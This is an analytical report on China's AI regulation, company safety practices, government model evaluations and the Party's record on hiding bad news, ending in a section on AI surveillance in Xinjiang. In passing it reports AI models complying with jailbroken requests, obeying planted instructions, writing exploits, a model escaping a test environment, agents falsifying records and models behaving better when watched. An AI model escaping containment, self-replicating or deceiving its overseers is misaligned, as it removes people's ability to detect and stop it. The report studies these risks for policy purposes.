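The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis in national law for stricter rules later, but sets no test that a model must pass. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious network-security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. They mainly address the security of networks and infrastructure, regardless of what software causes the damage.

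China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, are meant to protect consumers. They cover services that imitate a friend, partner or relative. In the draft of December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration proposed that companies remind users to take a break after two hours, bring in a human when a user threatened suicide, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children. It also proposed political content controls, as it does in nearly all its rules. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's richest companies, were going to disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached.

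Proposals on AI agents are more relevant to loss of control, because agents can run programs and move files without asking. The Cyberspace Administration issued an initiative on the global governance of agents around the time of the July conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended, writes in DigiChina's forum that speakers discussed whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers so that officials can monitor them for safety and ethics. An identity number would help the police find a robot's owner, but it would do little about a software agent that copies itself to a server abroad.

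### How much growth the Party will give up

The campaign against technology companies began with Ant Group's cancelled listing in November 2020, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. Over the next two years, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, limited children to about three hours of online games a week, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Investors lost more than $1 trillion by most estimates. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) describes the campaign as an effort to reassert Party control.

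The leadership eased off in spring 2022, when Shanghai was in lockdown and the economy was faltering. The Politburo promised to finish the campaign and support internet companies. In February 2025, Xi met entrepreneurs including Ma and the founder of DeepSeek.

The campaign is strong evidence that no Chinese company is rich enough to defy the Party, and that the leadership will accept enormous losses when it feels threatened. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because regulators targeted finance, shopping, games and tutoring while the state was subsidising chips and industrial technology. Advanced models belong in both groups, because they reach millions of people, as social networks do, and are also a technology in which Beijing is desperate not to fall behind.

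Chinese regulators relaxed the accuracy requirements in the generative AI measures between the draft and the final text, but kept the requirements on political content. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 required training data and output to be true and accurate, although no developer could guarantee that everything its language model wrote was true. It also required companies to retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating a prohibited answer. On 30 May, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission that called for better security governance of AI and, as the Associated Press reported, for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security". The final text of July was still looser than the draft. It asked companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted research and internal use.

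The State Council included a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Officials preferred narrower rules that they could change quickly. Companies can also persuade a regulator to amend a standard more easily than they can persuade the legislature to amend a law.

### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by attacking them, protect data, be open about their models' limits and study frontier risks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had already signed international commitments at the Seoul AI summit that May, alongside American and other companies. The Chinese commitments resemble those of American companies, but they come with no public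 reporting or penalties for breaking them.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes whose members represent China at international meetings and advise the government. It has no power to examine a company's model before release, although several of its members can test models.

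In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the most serious Chinese attempt to define unacceptable danger from AI. It sets "yellow lines" that should trigger stronger safeguards and "red lines" that no developer should cross. To apply it, evaluators consider the setting a model runs in, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

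The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biology and chemistry. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication and deception. China therefore has researchers who know how to test for dangerous capabilities, but no rule requires companies to pass their tests.

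### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings until 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each company in six areas on a scale from F (0) to A (4.0).

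| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
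| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 overall and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, which Chinese law covers in detail, but all three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, where graders looked for tests of dangerous capabilities. The reviewers attribute much of the credit the Chinese companies received to regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts. They call it "complete passivity" for a company to leave its strategy for highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance.

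Part of the gap is in disclosure. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. American companies also earn credit in the index for the published frameworks and whistleblowing policies they have adopted under pressure from journalists and their own staff. The institute reports that the leaders have backtracked too, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold.

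SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those results were available by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

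The 3.6% figure is misleadingly low. SemiAnalysis counted each size and variant separately and did not apply a flagship's results to its smaller versions, so a company such as Alibaba, with dozens of variants, was bound to score low. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, and DeepSeek says that it conducts safety evaluations and attacks its own models. SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American companies. But counting variants differently would not change the fact that the leading American laboratories have published safety reports for major launches and Chinese companies have published nothing comparable.

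### What tests of the models found

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

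The commerce secretary used the results to advertise American AI, and CAISI has orders to look for weaknesses in "adversary" systems, so its conclusions deserve some suspicion. But bias in the choice of questions can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%.

CAISI's later results are more mixed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even under a jailbreak, and that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. But the model refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits, which turn a software flaw into a means of attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards.

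The comparison is somewhat unfair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' additional filters switched on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any similar filters that Z.ai's own service may have. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, as CAISI did, and then remove the refusals that remain.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI published their first results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The best American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached 11. In tests on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so about 20 times.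 Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The weaker capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 justify weaker safeguards only up to a point. The model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no defenders. Bloomberg also reported that it broke out of one of the British institute's testing environments, although it did not then attack other companies.

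CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Moonshot evidently trained the model most carefully on politics in Chinese, the language that Chinese citizens and regulators read.

### New limits on open models

Until the autumn of 2026, companies were largely free to publish their models' weights. Reuters then reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* later argued that officials had probably not been very worried about the security risks, because the government had the power to block open releases and had not used it.

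On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models already do, including Kimi K3.
- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese training runs so far.
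- It ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, which could be performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the exports banned outright would include AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or replicating itself. These are dangerous capabilities in the strict sense, with measurable thresholds. But the ban would apply only to sending such a system abroad, so a company could still build and run it in China.

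The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention keeping core technology from leaking abroad. The draft supports both explanations. A ban on exporting self-replicating AI is at least partly a safety measure, whereas requiring a licence for any model in the top ten for training efficiency looks like a way to protect an industry. The same announcement also covers solar panels and gene therapies.

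The export controls would exempt weights that are already public, new open releases could receive automatic licences, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (20 November 2026) notes that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, though the final scope of the controls remains unsettled. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives laboratories a reason to rush out their largest models before the rule is final, which would be bad for safety.

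Companies have started to adjust anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both acted within weeks of the draft export ban, even though some customers want those functions. Alibaba released its newest flagship without weights, but it had also kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for commercial reasons, so its decision is weaker evidence of Beijing's influence than Tencent's. The companies also had good reasons of their own for caution, because hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

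If the controls lead to fewer open releases, accidents would be easier to contain and loss of control less likely, but other countries would depend more on Beijing, which could make them easier to coerce. ChinaTalk observes that the export catalogue has lately served as a list of goods whose supply gives China leverage, such as rare earths.

### A power to stop, and nothing to trigger it

Optimists argue that a state able to halt a chatbot over one sentence about Tiananmen could surely halt a dangerous one. The campaign of 2020 to 2022 showed that the state does have the means.

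Officials have difficulty knowing when to act. An inspector can find a political error by asking a model a question and reading the answer. But finding out whether a model can take over a network or would deceive its operators requires specialists, computing power and long trials, and the model may behave better while it is being watched. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. Kimi K3, for example, was released even though it was willing to write exploits. Any checks it passed beforehand either did not test for this or did not treat it as a reason to hold the model back.

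The public might not learn of a failure either. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell anyone else, which is also broadly true in the United States. Chinese laboratories have disclosed some problems in technical papers, including agents that exploited network access and crashed internal systems, but none of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. The authorities may therefore know more than outsiders do. The section "Past policy disasters: does bad news reach the top?" discusses whether bad news would get from regulators to Xi.

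Beijing could close much of the gap quickly. The Shanghai laboratory has tests, the commerce ministry has drafted thresholds for self-replication and escape, and the Cyberspace Administration already decides which chatbots can be released to the public. If Beijing required companies to pass such tests before using a powerful model internally, the argument that the Party would stop a dangerous system would be much stronger. In early November the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards, but it has not said whether they will include such tests.

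## Past policy disasters: does bad news reach the top?

A Chinese regulator can order a company to shut down a model, but somebody first has to tell the regulator that the model is dangerous. The people most likely to know may have good reasons to keep quiet. China's worst policy failures are the best available evidence of how often officials hide problems and what the leadership does once it finds out.

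### Would the Party pull the plug?

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the Party is determined to be able to stop any AI that threatens its authority. He explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, recorded soon after the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member who runs the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, said at Davos that China should invest in AI but cannot go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih thinks the leadership fears that somebody, abroad or inside the Party, will use AI to usurp its power. He therefore expects it to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, to stop the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek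 can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that job.

People usually see the Party's wish to hold on to power as a reason to fear Chinese AI. If Shih is right, that wish would also make the Party quick to stop a rogue system, because the Politburo would see a data centre full of tireless, expert-level AIs outside its control as a rival government.

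But Shih infers that the DeepSeek team exists from the habits of older companies, and he has a political danger in mind. He gives the example of pulling the plug when material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreads faster than censors can remove it. Censors would not notice an AI agent that quietly copied itself to a server abroad. Shih also says the Party will accept deaths or slower growth to avoid losing power, even when its survival is not at stake, and he thinks it would refuse to let scientists become more independent. Safety testing needs scientists independent enough to fail a model the leadership is proud of.

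Erich Grunewald, commenting on Tomás B.'s post, raises a worry about secrecy that supports the opposite view. Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, asks whether workers at any Chinese laboratory have resigned in protest over safety, as several have at OpenAI. An engineer in Hangzhou who discovers that a model is deceiving its testers can perhaps report it to superiors, but would take a serious risk by telling a journalist. Secrecy could therefore do harm by keeping such a discovery from Xi until it is too late, or from the rest of the world even if he knows.

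To stop a dangerous system, somebody has to notice the problem, the report has to reach people who can act, and they have to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers everywhere notice the problem 70% of the time. If reports in China get through 60% of the time and the leadership then acts 95% of the time, China would stop about 40% of dangerous systems. In a more open country with a more hesitant government, reports might get through 80% of the time and the government might then act 70% of the time, which would stop about 39%. So a leadership's willingness to act helps much less if its subordinates hide things from it.

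### The famine of 1959 to 1961

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine, most of them in the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) shows that the usual account cannot fully explain the famine. In that account, the harvest fell while officials who wanted to please Mao exaggerated it, so the state took too much grain. But after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still held about 2,300 calories a day for each person, nearly three times what the paper estimates people needed to stay alive. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. The paper also finds that during the famine years, and only then, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person.

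They explain this pattern by how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance from its past harvests and took a larger share from productive regions, intending to leave peasants enough grain to keep working. The following example uses invented numbers to show what happens when harvests fall by 15%, roughly the drop in the national harvest per person in 1959.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
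|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 212.5 |
| Left to eat | 140 | 162.5 |

The productive region loses more grain in absolute terms but still has to deliver its full quota, so its people have less to eat than those in the poor region. A government that could adjust its quotas after the harvest would have taken only 140 kilograms from the productive region and 12.5 from the poor one, leaving everyone with the planned 200.

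Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the deaths. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the economists reconstructed production from weather, land and population data. They also checked the pattern against the 1990 census, taking unusually few survivors born around the famine years as a sign that a county had suffered badly. They cite a separate estimate that political zeal in the provinces, which pushed quotas up, accounts for about 16% of the deaths.

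So lying was only part of the problem, because even an honest report of a bad harvest would have saved few people if nobody could change the quota before the grain left the village. Meng and colleagues attribute this rigidity to a weak state and to political tensions that made communication difficult. The best-known example of those tensions is the case of Peng Dehuai, the defence minister. His criticism of the policies behind the famine did reach the top, in a letter he wrote to Mao in July 1959. Mao denounced and dismissed him, then launched a campaign against officials who shared his doubts.

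The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after much of the dying was over. It cut city rations and let families cook for themselves again. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more than it exported. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and China has had no famine since. In public, however, the leadership blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and let peasants punish the officials, which gave local officials another reason to hide the next disaster.

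### Growth figures and satellite photographs

Chinese officials still have reasons to exaggerate their successes, even though China now has telephones, satellites and a far more capable state. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) measures this kind of exaggeration across many countries by comparing official growth with the change in a country's lights at night, as recorded by satellites. Lights tend to increase with economic activity and are hard to fake. If the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, autocracies are probably inflating their figures.

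Martínez used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that 2% becomes 2.7%. Over twenty years, that would make an economy look about 15% larger than it was. He found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification do not explain the gap between the growth autocracies report and the growth their light output suggests. A 2018 draft of his paper adds that the gap widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate, as in years of low growth and before elections.

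The 35% is an average for autocracies, so it does not measure how far off China's own figures are. It also does not show whether leaders are being deceived or are deceiving others. A leader who expects false figures can look for measures that his subordinates find harder to manipulate. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who was running a province and later became premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that growth figures were "for reference only" and that he looked at indicators such as electricity use instead.

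Martínez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, and mostly inflate public investment and government consumption instead. Similarly, Moonshot AI would gain little by misdescribing Kimi K3, because its weights are public and the British and American governments can therefore test it. Nobody outside a company can test a model that the company uses only internally.

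### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about a cluster of patients with a SARS-like illness. SARS is a coronavirus disease that had spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. Four days later the police made Li sign a statement that he had spread untruths. His hospital had already reprimanded Ai Fen, the head of its emergency department, for passing on the laboratory report that prompted his warning. The official case count barely rose while the city and provincial legislatures held their annual meetings in January.

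After officials initially concealed SARS, the Chinese government tried to prevent a repeat by setting up a national database in which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. When Covid appeared in Wuhan, local health officials insisted on approving cases first, and doctors hesitated to bypass them. According to later press reports, experts in Beijing first heard of the outbreak from documents leaked online rather than through the database.

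Beijing shares the blame with Wuhan. National health officials had restricted what laboratories could publish. Several laboratories had worked out the virus's genome by the first days of January, but none released it until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed meeting that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, but the government did not tell the public until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. By the Party's own account, Xi had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January.

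Beijing heard within days, though it may not have understood how bad things were, and the public heard roughly three weeks after Li's warning. This supports Grunewald's worry about the outside world more than it supports the idea that nobody dares tell Xi. If an AI accident had effects abroad, such a delay could be the most harmful part, since other countries would need to know what to look for.

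### Zero-COVID and its sudden end

Once the leadership was convinced, it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January. By spring it had nearly stopped the virus. For almost two years China had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person than the United States or most of Europe, and Party officials could reasonably call this a success.

The policy continued after the conditions that had made it work were gone. The Omicron variant spread so easily that in spring 2022 Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown. The whole country could see the harm. Patel asks Shih why nobody was "steering the ship" while workers disinfected airport runways. Shih again answers that the Party puts keeping its power ahead of good outcomes, and he adds that Xi has made it harder for anyone to disagree with him. Standing Committee members used to have equal rank in theory and occasionally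 overruled the general secretary. Xi has since moved most decisions into small groups that he chairs, where nearly everyone else ranks below him. Shih says that Xi removes colleagues who delay a policy he favours.

In October 2022 Xi defended zero-COVID at the Party congress. Officials loosened some rules in November. On 24 November a fire in an Urumqi building killed ten people. Many Chinese believed lockdown measures had made it hard to escape, and protests followed in cities across the country. On 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining restrictions. Winter was starting, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster shot, and the government had not approved foreign mRNA vaccines for general use. For weeks the authorities acknowledged only a few dozen deaths. In mid-January 2023 they raised the count to about 60,000 hospital deaths since early December. Most outside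 estimates of all deaths in the wave range from one to two million.

A government can therefore have the information and still not act on it, if changing course would embarrass its leader. When the Chinese government did change course, it moved within weeks and was badly prepared. Both the reluctance to change and the poor preparation matter for AI. Xi would presumably find it easy to shut down a chatbot that insulted him, but much harder to accept that a national programme he had praised for years had become too dangerous to continue.

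### How Beijing gets around its own officials

Chinese leaders know that subordinates deceive them, so they have created many other ways to get information. Xinhua's journalists write confidential reports for senior officials on matters they cannot publish. The Party sends inspection teams into the provinces, and citizens can petition higher authorities or call city hotlines. Shih says expertise from lower levels can reach higher ones through many channels. People who have lectured to the Politburo have told him that the questions afterwards are unscripted.

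Air pollution is an encouraging case. Local officials used to manipulate their cities' pollution readings, so the central government installed automatic monitors that sent data straight to Beijing. Michael Greenstone of the University of Chicago and colleagues found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by about 35% when the new monitors took over. The increase shows how much officials had been hiding and how much Beijing could learn by bypassing them.

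China's central leadership can act quickly on unwelcome news, as it did during the SARS outbreak. In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told foreign journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. Within about two weeks the leadership had dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the official count nearly tenfold, and by the summer the outbreak was over. The following year the army detained Jiang for writing about the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The authorities eventually withdrew their reprimand of Li Wenliang, but he had already died of COVID-19.

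Democracies also suppress bad news, but their commissions and journalists can expose it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard of the warning. A public commission explained the disaster within five months. In early 2020 President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadly, and later admitted that he liked to play it down in public. Woodward published the remarks before the next election, whereas no Chinese commission has been free to publish what Xi knew in January 2020.

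### When the leader's adviser is an AI

AI might make this problem better or worse. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that it would favour dictatorships, because it lets a central government process vast amounts of information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue nearly the opposite in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), and Farrell calls Harari's view "usefully wrong" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). An AI system learns from the data it receives, and in an autocracy much of that data comes from frightened citizens and flattering officials. If the government acts on the system's advice, people adjust their behaviour, and the next round of data appears to confirm the advice. Democracies have biased systems too, but courts, elections and newspapers give them other ways to discover a mistake.

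Eddie Yang tested part of this claim with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces his summary. The AI was less accurate at deciding what to censor when there had been more prior censorship and repression, because people who fear punishment stop writing the sentences it would need to learn from. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people said what they really thought and a ruler would most need the system to work. The Carnegie Endowment calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

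Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem. But his experiment also found that material from free countries can improve an autocracy's AI. Chinese developers can train on foreign text, which weakens the claim that their models must share the Party's blind spots. Waight, Yang and their colleagues (2026) report in *Nature* that Chinese state-coordinated media also influence models that Beijing does not regulate. Fortune (2026) describes a related audit of American models, which used 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the local language than in English. An official in Beijing who asked an American model in Chinese for a candid second opinion might therefore get a milder answer than he expected.

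None of these studies observed a government making decisions with AI, so the "spiral" remains unproven. Truex makes a plausible opposing case in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. Rulers depend on human agents with their own interests, and machines might reduce that dependence, as the air monitors did without any AI. Much probably depends on where the information comes from. A system that reads electricity meters and satellite pictures could reveal things a governor would hide from Xi, while one that summarises the governor's reports would repeat the governor's lies.

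### How an AI failure would differ

A dangerous AI system could cause harm much faster than a failed harvest or an epidemic. In Wuhan more than three weeks passed between Li's warning and the lockdown, and the last stage, from public admission to closing the city, took three days. Three days was fast for a government but would be slow against software that can copy itself in minutes. Officials can, however, cut the power to a data centre, and they had no similarly simple way to stop the virus. Early warning therefore matters more with AI than it did with COVID-19, because cutting the power no longer works once the system has spread.

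Unlike grain or viruses, AI agents can falsify their own records, as OpenAI's did after breaking into Hugging Face. In China, an AI system could therefore mislead its engineers, and the engineers or their managers could mislead officials. Inspection teams and confidential reports help only when people are hiding something. They would reveal nothing if the engineers sincerely believed that their model was safe.

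A failure would probably begin in a private company rather than a county government. Beijing has only a handful of leading laboratories to watch, whereas in 1959 it depended on reports from tens of thousands of communes, and company managers do not owe their jobs to a provincial Party secretary. But they do have a regulator to fear and investors to please, and those investors may include their local government. Shih points out that local authorities use borrowed money to finance technology start-ups, and that there have been many cases of corruption in the supposedly neutral panels that judge which firms deserve bank loans. City officials who had put public money into a laboratory would have much the same reason to protect it as Wuhan's officials had to protect their January meetings.

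A problem in one company's model would be easier to report than a danger in the whole national AI programme. Beijing could shut down the model, punish the founder and tell the public that the system had worked, much as it blamed local leaders after the famine. A warning that every leading laboratory in the country should stop would be more like telling Xi in the summer of 2022 that zero-COVID had failed. Shih says Xi cares about technology mainly because he wants to win the competition with the United States, so an official who gave him that warning would also be asking him to risk losing that competition.

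## Surveillance and censorship: how AI already serves political control

A leadership that cannot trust its officials' reports has a strong reason to watch the public directly. The Party has always done so, at first through work units, residence permits and secret personal files, and since about 2000 also through databases, cameras and AI. This record is the best evidence for the claim that the Party would use AI to make its rule permanent. It is also relevant to the claim about spread, because Chinese companies sell the same equipment abroad.

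### Do police purchases of AI reduce unrest?

Governments buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so finding many cameras and many protests in the same city is little evidence of whether the cameras work. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, avoids this problem.

They matched two kinds of records for China's prefectures, the administrative level between county and province. The first covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, which they took from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. The second covered almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from makers of facial-recognition AI. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people, about the population of the whole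 province.

When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were mostly reacting to it.

Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore used the weather to predict unrest, because it affects whether people turn out on a given day but gives police no separate reason to buy software. An algorithm picked the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The predicted unrest raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That figure depends partly on how the method randomly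 divides the data. Over 100 divisions, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

To test whether the purchases worked, the economists looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. In a prefecture where the police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised it by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. A comparable increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either. That makes it less likely that prefectures with more police AI were calmer just because they had modern, competent governments.

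Unlike the weather, the amount of AI each prefecture owned was not random. A government that buys a lot of police AI may also recruit informers or pay protesters to go home, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these tactics from the effect of AI. The economists accounted for police hiring, which barely changed the result. The main estimate is also imprecise. In its basic form, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it meets the threshold once the economists account for population.

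The AI also had almost no effect on unrest in ordinary weather. It reduced surges of local protest but did not end protest, and nothing in those years tested whether it could save the government in a national crisis. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

The police contracts helped the industry too. Within two years of winning a first security contract after local unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Many were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

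### Xinjiang's surveillance platform

The state has gone furthest in the north-western region of Xinjiang, where it has held up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in "political education" camps. One of its main tools was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police database built by a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, describes the phone app that connected officials to the database. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could see what the app required officials to collect and investigate, but they never had access to the central system.

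Officials recorded people's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, bank account, relatives, and religious and political status. The platform also collected data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones. It appears to have covered everyone in the region.

Much of what the system flagged was ordinary behaviour. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Other warning signs were donating to a mosque, using more electricity than normal, staying abroad too long, being related to someone with a new phone number, and "often avoiding using the front door". Few of these had a clear connection with terrorism, the government's stated reason for the system.

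After flagging someone, the platform sent an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questioned the person or their relatives, could check their phone, and reported whether they seemed suspicious. Human Rights Watch found that the authorities confined some people to their homes, barred others from public places or from leaving China, and sent others to the camps without access to a lawyer. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to the camps.

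The technology was fairly crude. Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's owner, investigate". People did most of the work. The authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households, and one of them complained that colleagues' eyes were red from the work the platform required. The app also scored the officials, and those who fell short could themselves come under suspicion.

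The Party therefore did not need advanced AI to lock up a large part of a minority. Better AI would mainly reduce the number of officials needed to extend such a system. At Xinjiang's ratio of officials to its roughly 25 million people, watching all of China as closely would take some 11 million officials. If machines could do most of their work, the government would no longer have to limit this kind of control for lack of staff.

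### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

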